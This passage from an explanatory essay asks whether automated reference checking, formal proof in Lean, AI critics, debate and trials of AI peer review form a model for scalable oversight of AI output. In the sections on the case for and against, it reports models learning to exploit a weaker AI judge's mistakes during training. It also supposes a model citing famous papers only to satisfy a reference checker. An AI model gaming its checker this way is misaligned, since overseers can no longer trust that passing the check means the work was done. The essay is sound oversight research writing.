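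Random human audits take the most work per paper, though some references are quick to check. İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references and could judge 280 of them from the existing record, while the other 46 needed a further search.

Small audits often miss fabricated references. If two of a paper's 39 references are fabricated and an editor checks five at random, the chance of finding at least one is 24%. But if the editor reads the sources behind five statements, and 17% of statements are wrong, the chance of finding an error is about 61%. At 15 minutes per statement, auditing five statements in each of 20 papers would take 25 hours, and the editor could then estimate the journal's error rate to within about seven percentage points.

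Many journals can afford random audits of citations, and authors cannot prepare for them without checking all their citations. Because the audited citations are chosen regardless of what an automated checker flags, an audit can also reveal that the checker has stopped catching the errors it was built to find.

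## Whether this is a model for AI-assisted oversight of AI output

An editor could look up all 60 references in a machine-written manuscript, but rarely has time. A program can search for them all and flag a few for the editor to examine. This is a simple form of AI-assisted oversight, in which people use AI to judge AI work that they cannot fully check themselves. AI safety researchers hope to supervise much harder work in a similar way, including work by systems more capable than their supervisors. They call the problem of supervising such work *scalable oversight*.

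### Why existence checks work

References suit automated checking because they largely meet five conditions:

1. There is an outside record of the truth. Publishers and libraries register most works before anyone cites them, and the citing author does not control those records.
2. Checking is far cheaper than producing. RefChecker costs about four cents per paper.
3. The verdict concerns a discrete item. A program can look up one reference without judging the rest of the paper.
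4. The checker's errors are independent of the author's. A language model may invent a title because it sounds plausible, but sounding plausible does not put the title in a publisher's database.
5. A person can settle disputes. An author who objects to a flag can send the editor a link to the work.

Zhao, Yin and colleagues call citations a "uniquely verifiable object" and consider science arguably the best case for removing hallucinated information, because it has good indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of review. Russinovich and colleagues similarly contrast references with technical claims, which often take an expert to assess. Even so, many fabricated references were published. Checking is feasible under these conditions, but someone still has to run the check and spend time confirming the flags.

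Whether a checker meets the fourth condition depends on its design. A database lookup meets it fairly well, but a language model checking references from memory may accept the same plausible titles that the writing model produced. The most reliable part is therefore an ordinary catalogue search, with AI used mainly to read untidy text and look for references the search didn't find.

Reference checking also differs from scalable oversight in what limits the overseer. An editor has the skill to check any one reference but lacks the time to check them all. Someone supervising a more capable system may be unable to settle even one disputed case, however much time they have.

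### The other checks under the same conditions

The other checks meet fewer of the conditions:

| Check | Outside record | Cost of checking | Discrete verdict | Independent errors | Person who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Usually | Very low | Usually | Yes, if it relies on a database | Yes, often in minutes |
| Support check | Only if the full text is available | Low to run, moderate to confirm | Often a matter of degree | Uncertain | Usually, after reading the source |
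| Internal check by a fixed rule | Arithmetic takes its place | Very low | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Internal check by a language model | Rarely | Low to run, high to confirm | Varies | Uncertain | Often only a specialist |
| Paper-mill screening | Rarely | Low to run, high to confirm | Only for some signals | Varies | Often nobody outside the mill |

Support checks are the most similar to existence checks, because they also compare the manuscript with a record that its author did not write. Their main weakness is in judging whether the cited paper supports the claim, on which even trained raters sometimes disagree. A language model doing the check may also misread a passage in the same way as the model that wrote the sentence.

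Some internal checks, such as GRIM, apply a fixed arithmetic rule, while others, such as a language model's objection to an experimental method, have no comparable standard to support them.

Paper-mill screening fits the model least. Some signals, such as a copied photograph, concern a single item, but public information usually doesn't show who wrote the manuscript.

Authors can create some of the missing conditions by linking each number to the file that produced it, as in Maier's experiment with AI scientists. A program can then check claims that can't be verified from the manuscript alone. This approach is most developed in mathematics.

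### Formal proof

In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language that a computer can check. Lean is the most widely used of these languages in recent AI work. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, so a reader does not have to trust the author or follow the argument.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three did. A formal proof of those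 results would have exposed this kind of mistake.

A person still has to check that the formal statement says what the paper says. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 makes the two sides equal and the statement false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

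In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but the phrase "comes with Lean code" could still mislead a reader who does not check the code, much as a real reference can mislead a reader who does not open the source.

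Comparing the statements can be a large task. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

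The kernel can have faults too. After AI agents helped to expose errors in Lean's kernel in August 2026, its developers added four more kernels so that users can check one proof with several programs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how two of them work together. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that its method of checking is consistent. That proof does not rule out faults in the compiler used to build con-leche, so the developers translated con-leche into the programming language Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The same fault is unlikely to occur in both compilers, so a proof that passes both kernels is very unlikely to have passed because of a compiler error.

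Formal proof is a better precedent for scalable oversight than reference checking, because it works on arguments that no person could read in full. It also shows how developers can make a system's errors independent by design. But it applies only to claims expressible in formal mathematics. Lean can verify a theorem about a statistical test, but not that a hospital recruited the patients or that their blood pressure fell.

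### Whether AI critics improve human judgement

For work without a formal standard, developers have tried training models to find faults and explain them to a person. A well-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the early findings. Critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, but the critics also reported problems that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own output was harder to criticise.

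More recent experiments test whether a person with AI help judges more accurately than the AI alone. If not, the human check adds no accuracy over accepting the AI's answer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on which an older model, GPT-4, was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and could question it before answering. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

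Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so earlier successes with human supervisors may not hold for newer models.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested a wider range of work, including long documents, factual questions and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and unaided people answered far fewer. The model was wrong and the human answer right in only 8.9% of cases. A perfect rule for choosing between them would therefore have reached 77.8%, but the best actual rule reached 69.3%, because the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

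People saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, which is lower by less than one question on the 122-question test set. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

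Splitting a question into smaller parts raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but did not change it on any of the three deception tests. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was deceiving someone. Manuscript checking could fail in a similar way, passing every reference and number in a paper whose overall argument is misleading.

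Debate gives more encouraging results for people. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but questioning a single AI adviser did not improve it.

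The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single adviser, because the experimenters made it argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a real reviewing tool should be right more often. The gain from debate also started from a low level, since guessing between two answers would give 50% and the design ensured that about half the participants began with a false belief. Still, the result suggests that an editor should see the best case against a flag as well as the case for it.

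Debates helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly before the debates, which left little room for improvement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about AI judges, but it studies a narrower task, in which a weaker model scores a stronger model's answers for use in training.

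The best result for AI assistance comes from a task that resembles reference checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed cases in which a court may rule against a party that has not responded. The tool made a recommendation on each legal requirement. Reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the benefit from correct advice outweighed the harm from wrong advice. On most requirements, assisted reviewers were at least as accurate as the tool alone. One likely reason is that they could check each requirement separately against the case documents.

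### When people defer, and when they ignore the tool

A shared critique can draw reviewers towards the same opinion. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average barely changed, but most of the disagreement disappeared. The trial covered only one paper, and the two groups were different people, so this could be chance. If the effect is real, a journal that showed all its reviewers the same AI report would get fewer independent opinions from the same number of people.

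At large conferences, more reviewers have ignored AI advice than followed it. ICLR 2025 ran a randomised trial in which a model suggested improvements to reviews that people had already written. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews and that 43% of them received suggestions. Reviewers updated their reviews about 27% of the time. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that the reviews improved but acceptance rates did not change.

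Timing may explain part of the difference. The ICLR reviewers had formed an opinion before they saw the AI's comments, while the four people in the small trial started from its critique. A journal could reduce deference to the AI by asking reviewers to record their own concerns first. This would not help with a list of flagged references, but deference matters less there because the editor can look up the cited work.

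### Shared blind spots

Using several AI reviewers instead of one helps only if they miss different errors. Litvak's test with 100 planted errors gives a rough measure of this. If the eleven ranked systems had missed errors independently at their observed rates, the chance of all of them missing the same error would have been about 1 in 6,500. But all eleven missed the same seven deletions.

Part of this overlap may arise because some errors are hard for anyone to find, and no people took the same test for comparison. But adding similar models is a poor way to find missing information. Running the same model three times did not help in Litvak's test either, although combining different models did.

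AI reviewers also agree with each other more than with people. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. AI reviews of the same paper also resembled each other more than human reviews did, and they repeated the same stock questions across unrelated papers.

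Two accurate reviewers would agree, so agreement between AI reviews is not itself an error. Human scores vary widely between reviewers, which limits how well anything can correlate with them. Still, three AI reviews that raise the same objection are much weaker evidence for it than three human reviews that raise it independently.

It is less clear whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that three AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than comparable human-written ones. Two people judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. The human-written paper was preferred in 17 of these 30 judgements and the AI-written one in 10, with three ties. Chance could easily produce that split, and choosing the most extreme pairs also makes disagreement between human judges and AI reviewers more likely.

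*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that AI reviewers did not specifically favor papers written with AI help. They gave all papers higher scores than human reviewers did. The two studies may both be right, because this one tested papers by people who had used AI, while the other tested papers that AI had written. Neither result shows whether a model overlooks factual errors made by a copy of itself, which matters more for oversight than the score it gives.

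The one-paper trial gives some direct evidence that self-checking can fail, because the AI rated its own critique 8 and found nothing wrong with it. But in the check of 2,500 AI papers, a second copy of GPT-5 reviewed the first copy's list of flags, and most of the flags were correct. A second pass by the same model can therefore remove careless mistakes, but it is unlikely to supply knowledge the model lacks.

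### Trials of AI review

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required AI to be the main author of every paper and used AI as the first reviewer. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each one from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

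The three models applied very different standards. Gemini's scores averaged 4.23 and GPT-5's averaged 2.30. On the papers that experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 2.73 points, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. The models did catch concrete faults, such as a statistic that differed between the text and a table. No expert scored the other 174 papers, so the trial could not show how many good papers the models had rejected.

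A separate program searched the web for every reference. It flagged none in 111 papers (44%) and at least one in each of the other 56%. The flagged references were not confirmed fabrications. If the program wrongly flagged just 2% of sound references, about 45% of papers with 30 sound references would receive a flag. Some authors admitted that their models had invented many references, but the 56% figure may greatly overstate how many papers contained fabricated ones.

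AAAI-26, a major AI conference, tested AI review on papers by human researchers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received a clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised and revised its draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day for under a dollar each.

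Across 5,834 survey responses, participants rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Nearly half of the responding reviewers and chairs said the AI had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. People chose whether to answer, so those with strong opinions may be over-represented.

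Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. The system found 76% of errors in technical correctness but only 45% of errors concerning a paper's significance. The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of the latter, so the system lost some valid criticisms when it wrote the final review. The test did not measure false alarms.

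These trials support using AI as an additional reviewer to find specific technical faults. They give much less support for letting it decide which papers deserve acceptance, because it performed worst on questions that had no discrete answer and couldn't be checked against an outside record.

### The case for the model, and the case against

Supporters can first argue that, for a few cents, a conference can check references that its reviewers would otherwise ignore. People must then review the flags, most of which are false, and their time costs far more than the automated check. But reviewing the flags still takes less work than looking up every reference.

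A second advantage is that the records are public, so a journal, an author and an outside critic can consult the same catalogue without having to trust the company that made the checker. Few other kinds of AI output have such a record. Courts publish their decisions and programmers can test code, but nobody can look up whether a business strategy is wise or whether a summary has left out something important. Organisations that want to oversee work without such a record will often have to create one, for example by requiring an AI agent to log every file it used.

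The most ambitious argument is that developers can train away any error that a program can detect. During training, a developer could check whether each reference a model produces exists and reward only those that do. The best models now rarely invent references when they choose their own sources. This fits the argument, although better search tools could also explain the improvement.

A model trained against a checker can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the models also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A model rewarded for every real reference could learn to cite famous papers whether or not they were relevant. Adding a support check to the reward would make this harder, but that checker's errors would then affect the training.

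The main argument against this model of oversight is that the parts people can check will improve while the rest stays the same. Zhao, Yin and colleagues describe visible hallucinations as probably "just the tip of the iceberg", because language models also influence the choice of real references. A clean reference list could then do harm by making a weak paper look careful.

If software checks for missing references, reviewers may have more time to look for other faults, such as an experiment that could not answer the paper's question. But they will do this only if the journal asks them to, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. The AAAI-26 trial could have tested this by giving AI reviews to a random half of the papers and comparing how many serious faults the human reviewers found in each half.

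Another reply is that the checkable part can grow. Twenty years ago, few mathematicians would have expected a computer to verify a proof millions of lines long, and linked data files could let programs check many numerical claims. This argument is convincing for calculations and code, but much weaker for questions such as whether a study measured the right outcome, because a person has to decide what the right outcome is before a program can check it.
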